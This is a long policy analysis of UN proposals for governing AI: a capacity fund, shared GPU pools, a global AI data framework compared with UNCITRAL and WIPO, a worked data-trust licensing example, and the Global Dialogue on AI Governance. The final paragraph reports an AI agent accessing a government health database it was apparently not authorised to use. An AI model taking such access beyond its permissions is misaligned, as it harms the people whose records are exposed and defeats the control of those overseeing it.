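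According to Guterres's paper, the growing number of announcements brings other risks. Funds may compete with one another or pay for things that countries don't need, and donors have no shared understanding of which measures work. Countries can also end up with many small pilots that nobody expands. These risks are good reasons for donors to coordinate, but also reasons to hesitate before creating another fund.

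He proposes a coordination platform that would not hold any money. Donors would meet every quarter to share their plans, agree on how to measure results and review a shared list of projects that need funding. Suppose two foundations are each planning an AI health centre in Nepal, and neither is paying for medical text in Nepali. If they learned this in March, one could switch to funding the text before signing contracts in June.

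The platform would be cheap and could start without the fund. It would be good at preventing duplication but much worse at filling gaps, because every donor would still decide for itself what to support. For example, the platform could show that nobody was paying for AI in Kiribati, but donors could still choose not to. The most convincing reason to have a fund is that only a fund with its own money could fill such gaps.

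Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). This falls between the shared facilities the Advisory Body had in mind and Guterres's national centres, but is closer to the shared facilities.

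Sharing can save a lot of hardware. If ten island states each bought 100 GPUs and used them for eight hours a day, their 1,000 GPUs would be idle two-thirds of the time. In principle, about 330 shared GPUs running day and night could do the same work. The real saving would be smaller because neighbouring countries have similar working hours, and while training runs can be moved to the night, urgent tasks such as translating for a nurse can't.

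Renting from a cloud company offers much the same advantage, because a customer pays only for the hours it uses. The case for a regional pool therefore depends on other benefits, such as keeping health data in the region or protecting small states from a supplier that raises its prices. Those benefits may well be worth paying for, but nobody has said who would pay. The summit's closing statement urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, but Xinhua's account gives no sums.

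### Aid cuts and the UN's own budget

The aid cuts that have hurt the global health funds are much larger than what Guterres is asking for. Britain's national income is roughly £3 trillion a year, so lowering its aid target from 0.5% to 0.3% removes about £6 billion a year, more than double the AI fund's entire target.

In his 2025 paper, Guterres acknowledged the "growing fiscal pressures" but called it short-sighted to cut AI investment now. A minister with a shrinking aid budget, however, has to compare an AI centre with vaccines and food, and the evidence for vaccines is far stronger. A successful appeal for AI could well take money away from better-tested programmes. Donors could reduce that risk by drawing their contributions from technology, trade or security budgets instead.

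The UN is also short of money. Its regular budget for 2026 is down from $3.72 billion the year before, and member states often pay late, which leaves it with less cash than the budget allows. The shortage affects the staff who would have to design the fund, negotiate with donors and help the least equipped countries apply. It doesn't directly reduce what the fund could spend, because voluntary contributions would be separate. A trust fund can charge donors for its running costs, but only after they have contributed.

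The next Secretary-General might do better to ask for less money, perhaps enough for a pilot in five countries. At about $8 million per country, the pilot would cost around $40 million a year, which one or two medium-sized donors could afford. If three of the countries were African and two were islands elsewhere, the pilot would test the fund both where other donors are active and where they are absent. Larger donors could then judge the fund by the results.

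## What would the global AI data framework do, and is WIPO its model?

The global AI data framework, the sixth recommendation of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, would supply shared rules and standard contracts for deciding who may use data, for what purpose and at what price. A fund could pay for medical recordings in Tigrinya, for example, but somebody would still have to decide those terms.

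The experts compared the framework to the work of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, which they thought might start the process. People sometimes mistakenly describe it as modelled on WIPO, the UN agency for patents, copyright and related rights. This makes the proposal sound stronger than it is, because WIPO's treaties bind the countries that join them, whereas governments can ignore an UNCITRAL model law.

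### What is "missing data"?

The Advisory Body pointed out that large parts of the world have very little data for AI to learn from. A model that advises farmers, for example, needs records of the local climate, soil and crop management, and often nobody has the equipment to collect them. Arguments about AI and data are usually about other problems, such as breaches of privacy and other misuse, or useful data sets that nobody has exploited.

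The gap affects individuals too. The experts compared it to informal capital. A family with no legal title to its house can't borrow against it, and a person with no birth record or payment history may be unable to get credit or government benefits. Developers can generate artificial data, but the experts expected this to fill only part of the gap. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, in a brief for the UN working group on data governance, warns that models can get worse when developers train successive generations on artificial data.

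Some of the missing data already exist, but the hospital or ministry that holds them has no safe way to share them. Standard contracts could help directly with that. Nobody has recorded the other missing data. The prospect of a licence fee may persuade a clinic to start recording, but somebody will probably have to pay up front for the work of recording a language like Tigrinya.

### What would the framework contain?

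The experts wanted shared definitions and principles for training data, because the same data set can have a different legal status in different countries. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital can treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify the patients from what remains. Under EU law, the records are still personal data if anyone could reasonably identify the patients. The same records could count as de-identified in the US and as personal data in the EU. With a shared definition, a buyer would know which standard the seller had used, although neither law would change.

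They also wanted common standards on the provenance (origin) of training data and on how developers may use it. The Global Partnership suggests recording the data's origin, collection method, licence conditions and any later changes. For example, the record for a set of Tigrinya recordings might show that three clinics made them in 2026, nearly all the patients were adults, and consent covers only medical uses. A developer could see that the set was a poor basis for a children's tool. If a tool later failed, a regulator could check whether the data or the model's design was at fault.

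Large developers have the least reason to welcome a disclosure standard. The Advisory Body called the market for AI data a "wild west" in which some companies take what they can and hide it in their models, while others sign exclusive contracts for valuable data. A company that benefits from secrecy is unlikely to adopt a voluntary standard unless governments refuse to buy AI systems that don't meet it.

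For sharing data, the experts proposed three mechanisms:

- **Data trusts.** People or organisations give access to their data as a group, through trustees who follow the terms the group has set. The members keep their legal rights.
- **Marketplaces for anonymised data.** Developers anywhere could buy data to train their models.
- **Model agreements.** These are standard contracts for access across borders, possibly with technical controls, such as software that ends access when a licence expires.

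The argument for trusts is that data rights mostly let people block uses of their data, and each person has to exercise them alone. A patient can refuse to share a medical record, but has no easy way to allow its use in cancer research while forbidding its use in advertising. Trustees can negotiate those conditions for thousands of people at once.

The experts also supported data commons, which are shared pools of data that many developers can use. For example, researchers might combine disease records with weather data from many countries and find health effects of climate change that they could not find in any single country's data.

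Governments could agree on these arrangements one at a time, so a dispute over marketplaces need not delay a standard contract for trusts. The framework would not store the data. The experts assigned the repository of data sets and models to the global fund, although GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* places it in the framework.

### What would it leave alone?

In their summary, the experts ruled out new data-related rights. In the full chapter, they added that the framework would not prescribe how existing rights apply internationally, and that the results "need not be binding law". National and regional authorities would keep control of data protection and competition policy, so patients in a country without a privacy law would still lack one. A reader of the summary alone could easily expect more, because its recommendation calls for "rights-based accountability across jurisdictions".

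These limits make the proposal easier for governments to accept, but they undermine one of the arguments for it. The Advisory Body warned that only collective action could stop countries from competing to attract developers with loose rules on data. Standard contracts make it easier to share data carefully, but a government can still offer looser rules than its neighbours.

The experts also heard in consultations that few of the many earlier proposals for sharing data had produced results. They did not examine the reasons in detail, so it is unclear whether a lack of standard terms was the main obstacle. If data holders mostly lacked money or saw no benefit in sharing, better contracts would make little difference.

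### How do UNCITRAL and WIPO make rules?

The Advisory Body gave WIPO a limited role. It noted that WIPO was already dealing with copyright and the protection of indigenous knowledge and cultural expression, and listed WIPO, the OECD and the World Trade Organization among the organisations that could support the process. The comparison with UNCITRAL appears in both the summary and the full chapter, where the experts cited its model laws on electronic commerce, cloud computing and identity management. They named UNCITRAL only as an example of an agency that could begin the work.

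At UNCITRAL, government delegates negotiate a text over several years. Some texts are model laws, which are meant to bring domestic laws closer together and which a parliament can enact, change or ignore. Others are conventions, which are meant to create a single international standard for the countries that join, such as one on cargo documents that was due for signature in Ghana in October 2026, according to eTrade for all. Other texts need no legislation, such as arbitration rules that companies can write into their contracts. The model agreements in the data framework would be closest to this last kind.

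Optional rules can spread widely. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996), a resolution on UNCITRAL's best-known digital text, only recommended that states give the model law "favourable consideration". By UNCITRAL's count, 88 states have since adopted legislation based on it or influenced by it. That is a good result for an optional text, although it took 30 years and some of those laws may differ considerably from the model. Electronic commerce was also an easier subject, because almost every government wants online contracts to be valid, whereas governments disagree much more about who should control data.

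WIPO administers treaties such as the Berne Convention on copyright, which bind their members. It also runs international filing services. For example, an inventor can file one application to seek patents in more than 150 countries, although each national or regional office still decides whether to grant a patent. Fees for these services provide most of WIPO's income.

The nearest WIPO precedent for a provenance standard is a 2024 treaty on genetic resources. Countries that join must make patent applicants disclose the origin of the genetic resources, or related traditional knowledge, on which their inventions are based. A similar treaty for AI could require developers to disclose where their training data came from. But governments discussed the genetic resources treaty for more than two decades before adopting it. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white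 paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) cautions that making new international law is slow compared with the pace of the technology.

The choice of pattern would determine whom the framework could bind:

| Pattern | What it might contain | Who would have to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL-style model contract | A standard licence for training data | The parties that sign it |
| UNCITRAL-style model law | Rules that fill gaps in data contracts | Parties under the law of a country that enacts it, unless they agree otherwise |
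| UNCITRAL-style convention | Uniform rules for data contracts across borders | Countries that join, and companies through those countries' laws |
| WIPO-style treaty | A duty to disclose where training data came from | Countries that join, and developers through those countries' laws |
| WIPO-style register | A paid international record of data sets and licences | Nobody, unless a treaty or national law made registration compulsory |

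WIPO's funding model would be hard to copy. Inventors pay its fees because a patent gives them an exclusive right. Registering a data set would give its holder no such right, since the experts ruled out new ones and most legal systems don't treat data as property. A register could still earn some money by making sellers' claims more credible, but probably much less than patents do.

UNCITRAL is the better model for the sharing mechanisms, where both sides want a deal and mainly need clear terms. It is a weak model for the provenance standards, because the companies with the most to disclose could decline to use them. A WIPO-style treaty or strict national laws would achieve more there, if governments could agree on them.

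### A worked example: medical recordings in Tigrinya

UNCITRAL is already drafting rules for contracts under which one party provides data to another. They show how the model agreements in the Advisory Body's proposed framework might work, though they are separate from that framework and not specific to AI. The example below uses UNCITRAL's *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026), published in February. Delegates have since revised parts of it.

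Suppose three Ethiopian clinics record 2,000 consultations in Tigrinya, each lasting 15 minutes. They place the 500 hours of recordings in a data trust. A German company offers the trust $100,000 for a three-year licence to train a tool that translates what patients tell their doctors.

#### Who consents, and who gets paid?

Every patient would have to agree to the recording, the trust's role and the use of the recording to train AI. A patient who refused should still get the same treatment. The nurse and any relative whose voice is on the recording would also have to agree. The trustees could then approve the German licence without contacting 2,000 people again, provided it stayed within the terms those people had accepted.

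If the trust paid $60,000 to people who transcribe and check the recordings and $20,000 for storage and legal advice, it would have only $20,000 left, or $10 per patient. The trustees might do better to spend this money on the clinics, or to accept less cash in return for free use of the finished tool. They could also insist on decent terms for the transcribers, because the Global Partnership reports that people who label data for AI often have short contracts and low, irregular pay.

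#### Which law applies?

The contract would name the law that governs it, but the parties can't use that clause to escape privacy law. Ethiopian law would govern how the clinics collect the recordings and send them abroad. EU data protection law would apply to what the company does with them in Germany, even if none of the patients has ever been to Europe.

Under UNCITRAL's draft, privacy and intellectual property laws take precedence over the contract rules, and the data provider, here the trust, must supply the data lawfully. If one clinic had forged its consent forms, the company could therefore bring a contract claim against the trust, in addition to any action by a regulator. The claim might bankrupt a trust with $20,000 in reserve.

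#### What happens if the contract is silent?

The draft rules fill gaps that the parties have left. Unless the contract provided otherwise:

- the company could use the recordings for any lawful purpose, with no time limit
- it could not pass the recordings to anyone else
- the trust could go on using them and license them to other developers
- the company could pass on "derived data", meaning new data it had made from the recordings, if they were sufficiently distinct from the originals

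The rule on lawful purposes poses the greatest danger to the trust. EU privacy law would probably stop the German company from using the patients' voices in advertisements, because the patients agreed only to medical uses. A developer in a country with weak privacy law might face no such restriction. The trust's standard contract should therefore list the permitted uses, and it must also state the three-year limit.

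Derived data are harder to deal with. According to UNCITRAL's explanatory note, anonymising personal data is not enough on its own, so the company couldn't remove the names and resell the recordings. In March 2026, delegates agreed to exclude anything that somebody could turn back into the original data or use as a substitute, according to *70th session of UNCITRAL Working Group IV*, an account by ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre that took part.

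The February draft does not settle whether a trained AI model counts as derived data. If it does, a translation tool would probably pass the March test, because nobody could use it in place of the recordings. A model that generates realistic consultations in Tigrinya might fail, since another developer could train on its output instead of paying the trust.

#### Where could it fail?

Suppose the company breaks the agreement and the trust is legally entitled to get its data back. Under the draft, the company could satisfy that claim by erasing the recordings from its systems, as long as the trust still had a usable copy. The draft has no specific rule for a model the company has already trained on the recordings. ICLRC reports that delegates discussed erasure in March, including for derived data, but doesn't describe an agreed solution. A trust that wanted to cover trained models would have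 to write its own clause, such as one ending the company's right to sell the tool.

The clause would be hard to enforce, because a lawsuit in Germany could easily cost more than the licence was worth, and the company would know that. A model agreement could include cheap online arbitration, or require the company to leave a deposit with a third party. Either would help a small trust more than extra rights it couldn't afford to defend.

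The recordings might also reach a developer without passing through the trust. A clinic could use a foreign company's free transcription app and give the company the same conversations in exchange for the service. At an online meeting in June 2026, some participants wanted the rules to exclude certain exchanges of data for digital services, partly because privacy and consumer laws already cover them. Some also thought the rules should not apply to a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop an AI model, according to UNCITRAL's *The “passive” provision of data* (2026). Others argued that a narrow scope would make the rules much less useful. That is surely true for AI, because developers get a lot of data through services and published text.

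### Objections to the design

Anonymised data may still identify people. The Global Partnership notes that AI models have been able to re-identify individuals even after training on de-identified or aggregated data. Voice recordings are especially hard to anonymise because a voice is a clue to identity, and even a written transcript may identify a patient if it mentions a rare disease and a small town. This risk is a strong objection to selling health recordings in an open marketplace, but a much weaker one to selling soil measurements.

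The trust could reduce the risk by keeping the recordings on its own computers and letting the company train its model there. UNCITRAL's draft allows for this kind of access as well as delivery of a copy. But the company would still take away the finished model, so the trust would need someone who could test whether the model repeats what patients said. Few clinics in Ethiopia or Germany employ such a person, but several trusts could share one.

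A patient may also withdraw after the model has been trained. The company can delete her recording, but the model may retain some of what it learned from it, and the Global Partnership warns that this information can carry over into later versions. How serious this is depends largely on the model's size. A company that adapted a small model with 500 hours of speech can retrain it without her 15 minutes, and the licence could require this at every scheduled update. But no company is likely to retrain a general-purpose model that cost many millions of dollars because one patient in Ethiopia withdrew.

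The consent form should therefore explain that withdrawal prevents future training but may not undo past training. Some privacy laws may not accept that compromise. A cautious trust would license health recordings only for small models with a defined use, at least until developers can reliably remove what a large model has learned.

Marketplaces may also favour rich buyers. A large company can pay more than a start-up in Addis Ababa, and the Global Partnership argues that a small group of developers already captures most of the value of other people's data. But one buyer's use of data doesn't leave less for the next, as it would with land or oil, so the German company's licence harms the start-up's access only if it is exclusive. UNCITRAL's default rule lets the trust license the same recordings to others, but the parties can agree otherwise. Trustees struggling to pay for storage might find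 an offer of $500,000 for exclusive rights hard to refuse.

A marketplace could ban exclusive licences for data collected with the help of public money, and charge local developers less. The large company would still have more computing power and more engineers, so it would probably build the better product, but equal access to data would give the start-up a chance to build something the large company had overlooked.

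Conflicts between national privacy laws are the hardest problem for a framework that leaves those laws unchanged. The Global Partnership warns that developers may move training to wherever protection is weakest. A model agreement can require both sides to follow the stricter of two laws, which works well when one law demands more than the other. It doesn't help if one country bars health data from leaving its territory. The developer would then have to train the model in that country, which may not have enough suitable computers.

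A single global privacy law would remove the conflict, but the Global Partnership thinks uniform rules on data flows could deepen existing inequalities. It prefers common technical standards, with each country deciding who gets access. The Advisory Body's approach is similar, and is probably the only one governments would accept. But under it, many cross-border licences will still need advice on at least two legal systems. A large developer can easily pay for that advice but a trust run by three clinics can't, so free legal help would be one of the most useful things to offer alongside the model contracts.

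## Who is working on international rules for AI data now?

No international body has taken on the global AI data framework as the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed it. The closest substitute is a UN working group that covers all kinds of data, which was still preparing its report in November 2026. UNCITRAL is drafting optional rules for data contracts, and WIPO has started two forums on AI and intellectual property. None of these bodies appears to have agreed on a text about AI training data yet.

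### The working group on data governance

The group that governments requested in the Global Digital Compact is part of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which UNCTAD supports. Its task is to recommend "equitable and interoperable" arrangements for data. "Interoperable" means that countries' systems and rules can work together without being identical. The recommendations may cover general principles, interoperability, ways to share the benefits of data, and the movement of data across borders. All four subjects affect AI training data, which is not a separate item.

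Of the working group's 54 members, 27 are governments, eight come from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from technical organisations. The membership list on UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and Germany, but not Britain or France. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold 18 of the 27 government seats, so the regions mostly absent from earlier AI agreements are well represented.

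Microsoft and Alibaba have seats, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not. These large AI developers know the most about where training data come from. UNCITRAL and WIPO take part as observers. Wendy Hall, who helped write the Advisory Body's proposals, co-leads the work on data flows.

#### Why is the report taking so long?

In March 2025, CSTD (2025) suggested a maximum of five meetings, with a report to the commission in April 2026 and to the General Assembly before 10 September. The group has held more meetings than that:

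| Meeting | Date | Main item on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–2 May 2025 | Terms of reference |
| Second | 3–4 July 2025 | Terms of reference and work plan |
| Third | 15–16 September 2025 | Summaries of members' views |
| Fourth | 18–19 November 2025 | Main elements of the report |
| Fifth | 2–3 March 2026 | Structure and content of the report |
| Sixth | 18–19 June 2026 | First full draft |
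| Seventh | 8–9 September 2026 | Preparation of the report |
| Eighth | 4–5 November 2026 | Preparation of the report |

Much of the delay came at the start, when members rejected the commission's draft terms of reference and started over, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died in autumn 2025, and the commission nominated Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as interim chair.

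The group may still meet its deadline, because the Assembly's 81st session runs until September 2027. In autumn 2025, members were asking whether the commission could receive the draft in 2027 instead of 2026. The commission has since made data governance its priority theme for 2026–2027 (WHO, 2026), so its 2027 session now seems the natural place to finish the report.

#### What did the members ask, and what did they hear?

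In August 2025, the group sent members and observers a survey on each of its four subjects. The answers show how broad the task is:

- **Principles:** 28 contributors discussed which principles matter most and where they conflict. Their examples included openness against privacy, and national control against free movement of data.
- **Interoperability:** The 31 contributions covered language and culture as well as law and technology. The summary warned that linking data systems could lower standards of data protection and strengthen companies that already dominate their markets.
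- **Benefits:** 23 contributors considered social and environmental gains as well as money. They wanted more research on who actually gains from data-driven innovation.
- **Data flows:** The 25 contributions described laws and trade agreements that help data to move, and the lack of skills, infrastructure and bargaining power that leaves poorer countries with bad terms.

A drawback of dividing the work this way is that a decision on one subject can settle another. If members agreed under "data flows" that companies may freely copy public data abroad, there would be little left to negotiate under "benefits". Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change, who sits on the group, asked it to work across the four subjects (Gurumurthy (2026), in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*).

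#### Is AI training data in the draft?

The UN CSTD working group on data governance is addressing AI data, but probably not in much detail. Members discussed a "zero draft", the UN's term for a first full version, in June 2026 (UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026)). The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes the draft as saying that AI systems "depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and that the governance of AI and of data therefore needs coordination. The quoted sentence acknowledges the subject of the Advisory Body's proposed standards but doesn't set a standard.

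The same organisation asked members to consider adding common expectations for recording where training data come from, licensing and payment arrangements, and recognition of data trusts. The draft probably did not already cover these subjects well. The request may have some influence because Claire Melamed of the Global Partnership is one of the group's two vice-chairs.

One of its suggestions would improve on the Advisory Body's version by setting different rules for data used to train a model and data that people enter when they use one. Suppose a nurse in Lusaka types a patient's symptoms into a model that runs in Ireland. The provider can delete the text once the model has answered, but may be unable to do so after training a model on it. A single rule for both transfers would be either needlessly strict for data entered during use or too lax for training data.

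The Global Partnership also raises a problem with open government data. Many governments publish maps, statistics and other records for anyone to use, and AI developers increasingly collect them. Some of those governments have no clear policy on whether this is acceptable or whether they should get anything in return.

The group met twice more after June, in September and November. UNCTAD's notices for these meetings, *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) and *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026), describe them as preparation for the same report, and neither mentions a new draft.

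#### Where do members disagree?

At the first meeting, United States delegates said that governments should manage data nationally, and that the group should share information and help countries build capacity instead of writing universal principles. They also opposed any mention of the UN's development goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on those goals and on equity. The Gambia and civil society members wanted explicit references to unequal power over data.

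The members avoided that dispute in July 2025 by citing the Compact's paragraph on the group without repeating its wording. This let the work begin but left the disagreements unresolved, and they are likely to return when members have to approve recommendations.

Members also argued about how to record disagreement. The United States wanted every published text to require consensus, including summaries of dissent, so a lone dissenter could have blocked the report from saying that no other member shared its position. Under the compromise, members first try to agree on a description of their differences. If they can't, the chair writes a note that sets out the opposing views without presenting either as the majority's. If 53 members supported a standard on training data and one opposed it, a reader of the note might think the group was evenly divided.

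### UNCITRAL's data contracts

UNCITRAL has gone further than the working group, but on a much narrower subject, rules for data contracts. Delegates have made progress partly because the rules do not affect privacy or intellectual property law, so they do not have to agree on who should own data before they agree on when a buyer may pass it on.

But the draft consists of provisions for parliaments to enact, which a clinic can't sign, so somebody would still have to write the standard licence. The February 2026 draft also left the status of trained models unsettled, which is what an AI developer would most want to know.

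The working group could recommend that UNCITRAL finish these rules, settle the question about models and publish an accompanying standard contract. That would avoid a second negotiation on the same subject, and UNCITRAL is already an observer.

### WIPO's two forums

WIPO launched its AI Infrastructure Interchange in March 2026. WIPO (2026) describes it as a dialogue on practical problems involving AI and intellectual property, with a focus on infrastructure. It does not set policy or legal standards. Such infrastructure might include a common identifier that lets a developer find out who owns a song and whether it is available for training. A good identifier would make licences cheaper to arrange, but it wouldn't require anyone to buy a licence.

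The second forum is the Global Forum on IP and AI, planned for November 2026. It replaces the WIPO Conversation, a series of meetings that drew nearly 20,000 participants from 174 countries over five years. One session was entirely about data. WIPO presents the Forum as another platform for dialogue, so it may help governments understand the subject, but it is not a negotiation.

Governments negotiate in WIPO's copyright committee. At its 47th session, the committee agreed to develop a study of how laws and policies treat AI training and copyright, according to the International Publishers Association. Its 2026 calendar had two more sessions, the second from 30 November to 4 December. A study could lead to a treaty, though probably not for many years.

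Even a successful copyright treaty would cover only some of what the Advisory Body had in mind. Copyright protects books, songs and photographs but generally not facts, so a farmer's rainfall records or a clinic's test results would mostly fall outside it. Poorer countries lack these kinds of data.

### Which parts of the proposal have no home?

The table compares the parts of the Advisory Body's sixth recommendation with current work. It lists the three sharing mechanisms separately because they have fared differently.

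| Part of the recommendation | Nearest current work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and principles | The working group's review of existing data principles | Agreement, and definitions specific to AI training |
| Standards on origin and use | A mention of provenance in the working group's zero draft | A body that is drafting the standards |
| Data trusts | UN workshops on shared data | Agreed rules for trustees |
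| Marketplaces for anonymised data | None found at the UN | Rules, and an organisation to run them |
| Model agreements | UNCITRAL's draft rules for data contracts | A contract that the parties can sign |

**Definitions and principles** clearly belong with the working group. In June 2025, its secretariat compiled principles from existing policies and research, and found that consent, transparency, accountability and human rights came up repeatedly. Members had also planned papers on defining and classifying data, but the chair paused that work when some objected to starting before the group had terms of reference.

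Definitions matter for AI because a developer who collects public profiles from several countries could face different rules in each. India's data protection act of 2023, for example, does not cover publicly available personal data. At a consultation held by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, participants asked what protection such data should have when developers use them for training (ODET (2026)).

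The most serious gap is in standards on the origin and use of data. None of the UN bodies here is writing the disclosure rules that the Advisory Body wanted, though the Global Partnership points to an existing international standard for managing AI systems that has a section on data. ISO, which publishes that standard, is an observer in the working group.

**Data trusts** have supporters but no institution backing them. In February 2026, ODET brought members of the working group together with people who run shared data projects, because governments had asked for practical examples. ODET has since recommended further work on "data fiduciaries", neutral intermediaries much like trustees. Its examples suggest that the difficulty is paying for shared data projects after the first grant ends, which a definition or model contract would not solve.

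The lack of an international forum for **marketplaces** matters less, because health data are poorly suited to them and developers can often get soil or weather records through a simple licence.

China may try to fill some of these gaps. In March 2026, a non-governmental World Data Organisation opened in Beijing, with plans to recommend standards and act as a "trust anchor" for cross-border data, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026). Its secretary-general, Yang Jie, previously ran the state-owned company China Mobile. One of the working group's vice-chairs attended the launch. When DENIC wrote, the founders had not published a charter or a list of founding members, so it is too early to say whether other countries would accept the organisation's standards.

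### Free flow, national control or payment?

*The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes three dominant approaches to data. The United States treats data mainly as an economic asset and favours open flows, with privacy laws for particular sectors. China treats data as a strategic resource, and its rules on sending data abroad are among the world's strictest. The European Union starts from individual rights and sets conditions on data transfers. Many countries mix these approaches. Japan, for example, combines strong privacy rules with policies that favour innovation.

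Some members of the working group also want the people and communities who supply data to share in the proceeds, a demand that applies to all three.

#### The case for free flow

Small countries may have the most to gain from letting data cross borders. A country with 20 cases of a rare disease each year can't train a useful diagnostic tool on its own records, but 50 such countries could pool 1,000 cases a year. Local developers also need computers in other countries. Africa has well under 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to ODET, so a strict ban on sending data abroad could stop an African start-up from training its model.

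Several trade agreements already set standards for cross-border data, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Bovarini and colleagues point out that these agreements cover only some of the UN's members. A wider deal has proved difficult. In March 2026, 65 of the WTO's 166 members signed an agreement on electronic commerce. DENIC lists electronic contracts, customs duties and consumer protection among the agreement's contents, but no rule on data flows.

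Open borders for data don't give everyone the same ability to use it, which weakens this case. If Malawi and California exchanged all their data freely, Californian companies would probably make more money from both sets than Malawian companies would. Pooling data helps the small country only if it also gets access to the resulting tool.

#### The case for national control

A government can make rules for medical records, but it has little power to enforce them once the records are in a country whose courts won't help. If a developer has trained a large model on the records, the damage may also be permanent. Keeping sensitive data at home prevents this and gives the government bargaining power, because it can require a foreign developer to train local staff or supply the finished tool in return for access.

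This argument is strongest for health and security data, and for governments that have somewhere to store them. ODET warns that without data centres and staff, commitments to control data remain "on paper". A law requiring records to stay in the country could leave them on an old hospital server that is easier to break into than a foreign cloud.

National control of data also differs from control by the people the data describe. South African law forbids officials from demanding a reason when someone requests government information, but participants in an ODET consultation said officials regularly do. They also said officials routinely refuse to supply documents in formats that computers can process. Giving such officials more power over data could leave local developers with less data.

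"Sovereignty" can mean different things in this debate. China uses national authority to restrict what data leaves the country. American delegates appealed to state sovereignty in the working group to resist international principles, while US law leaves most data free to move. The two governments could therefore agree that each country should decide for itself and still disagree about how freely data should cross borders.

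#### The case for payment

The basic argument is that it is unfair for speakers of a language to provide the recordings for a company's product when they may end up paying for it. Gurumurthy wants rights in data to include "participation, representation, and benefit sharing" as well as individual control (Gurumurthy). The South Centre made a related case for countries of the global South in *SC Input to UN CSTD WG on Data Governance Track 3* (2026).

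Payment can also fund data that nobody would otherwise collect. Participants in ODET's consultation in Pretoria said that many African communities hold knowledge collectively, so one person's consent isn't enough to let a company use it.

The main difficulty is deciding how much to pay each contributor. ODET notes that once developers have combined many data sets, it is hard to tell how much any one contributed. Payment by volume would be simple, but small contributors would receive almost nothing. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion words and sets aside $100 million a year for everyone who supplied them. The 500 hours of Tigrinya consultations might contain about 3.9 million words, which would earn the clinics' trust $39 a year. Under the licence described earlier, the trust would receive $100,000 for three years.

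The licence raises more money because it puts a price on something scarce before the company gets it. A South African speech data set works this way. African researchers can use it for free, while everyone else pays a fee that funds collecting more local data. This approach doesn't require tracing anything through a model. ODET thinks the commission should look at such licences more closely.

It doesn't help people whose writing or music is already in a model. They would need a court judgment, a collective settlement or a law that makes developers pay. A high price could also lead a company to leave a small language out of its product.

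#### Can countries combine them?

Under the South African licence, data can cross borders, the people who manage the data make the decisions about it, and outside users pay. So the three aims are easier to reconcile for one data set than in a single principle for all data. For example, weather records could move freely, identifiable health records could stay under national control with supervised access, and new language recordings could carry a fee for commercial use.

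A project in Malawi already makes this kind of distinction within a single service. People without smartphones can call a free phone line to report emergencies, and locally trained software transcribes what they say. The project keeps the recordings it uses to train the software separate from the emergency reports, and it usually deletes the reports after use.

The working group could recommend rules for a few types of data like these without first deciding whether data in general should flow freely. Members would still argue about borderline cases, such as hospital statistics that might identify patients in a small town. Those arguments would be more manageable than the general one over data flows, which UNCTAD said in 2021 was at an "impasse".

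## What does the UN dialogue on AI governance do, and what came of its first session?

The dialogue is the only one of the three proposals that governments have turned into an institution. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't make rules, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The main document from the first session is a non-binding 18-page summary by its two chairs.

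### What did governments change?

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a dialogue in which governments and others would share good practice, help make national rules compatible, voluntarily report serious AI incidents and discuss the findings of a scientific panel. To make their rules compatible, Kenya and Brazil could, for example, keep different AI laws but accept the same safety documents, so a company selling a medical tool in both countries would prepare them only once.

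The General Assembly created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). No government asked for a vote. The result resembles the proposal, with some important differences:

| | Advisory Body (2024) | General Assembly (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Place | Alongside existing UN meetings | The same, alternating between Geneva and New York |
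| Participants | Governments, companies and civil society | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Serious AI incidents | Voluntary reports | Not mentioned |
| Scientific Panel | Discussion of its reports | Presentation of its annual report |
| Result | Shared understanding, without binding rules | A yearly summary by the Co-Chairs, and agreed "common understandings" in the second cycle |

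The Assembly listed seven subjects for the dialogue: safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, AI's wider effects on society, the compatibility of national approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open software, data and models. The list does not include standards for the origin of training data, though open data is a closely related subject.

Meeting once a year is a drawback because AI advances so fast. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Scientific Panel reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would grow about three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions. Meeting every six months would have helped a little, but governments still couldn't keep up with AI.

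The loss of incident reporting is more serious, although the original idea also had a weakness, because governments can only exchange information that companies have given them or that they have found out for themselves. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. The breach happened in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's delegates could not have reported it in Geneva even if the programme had included an hour for incidents.

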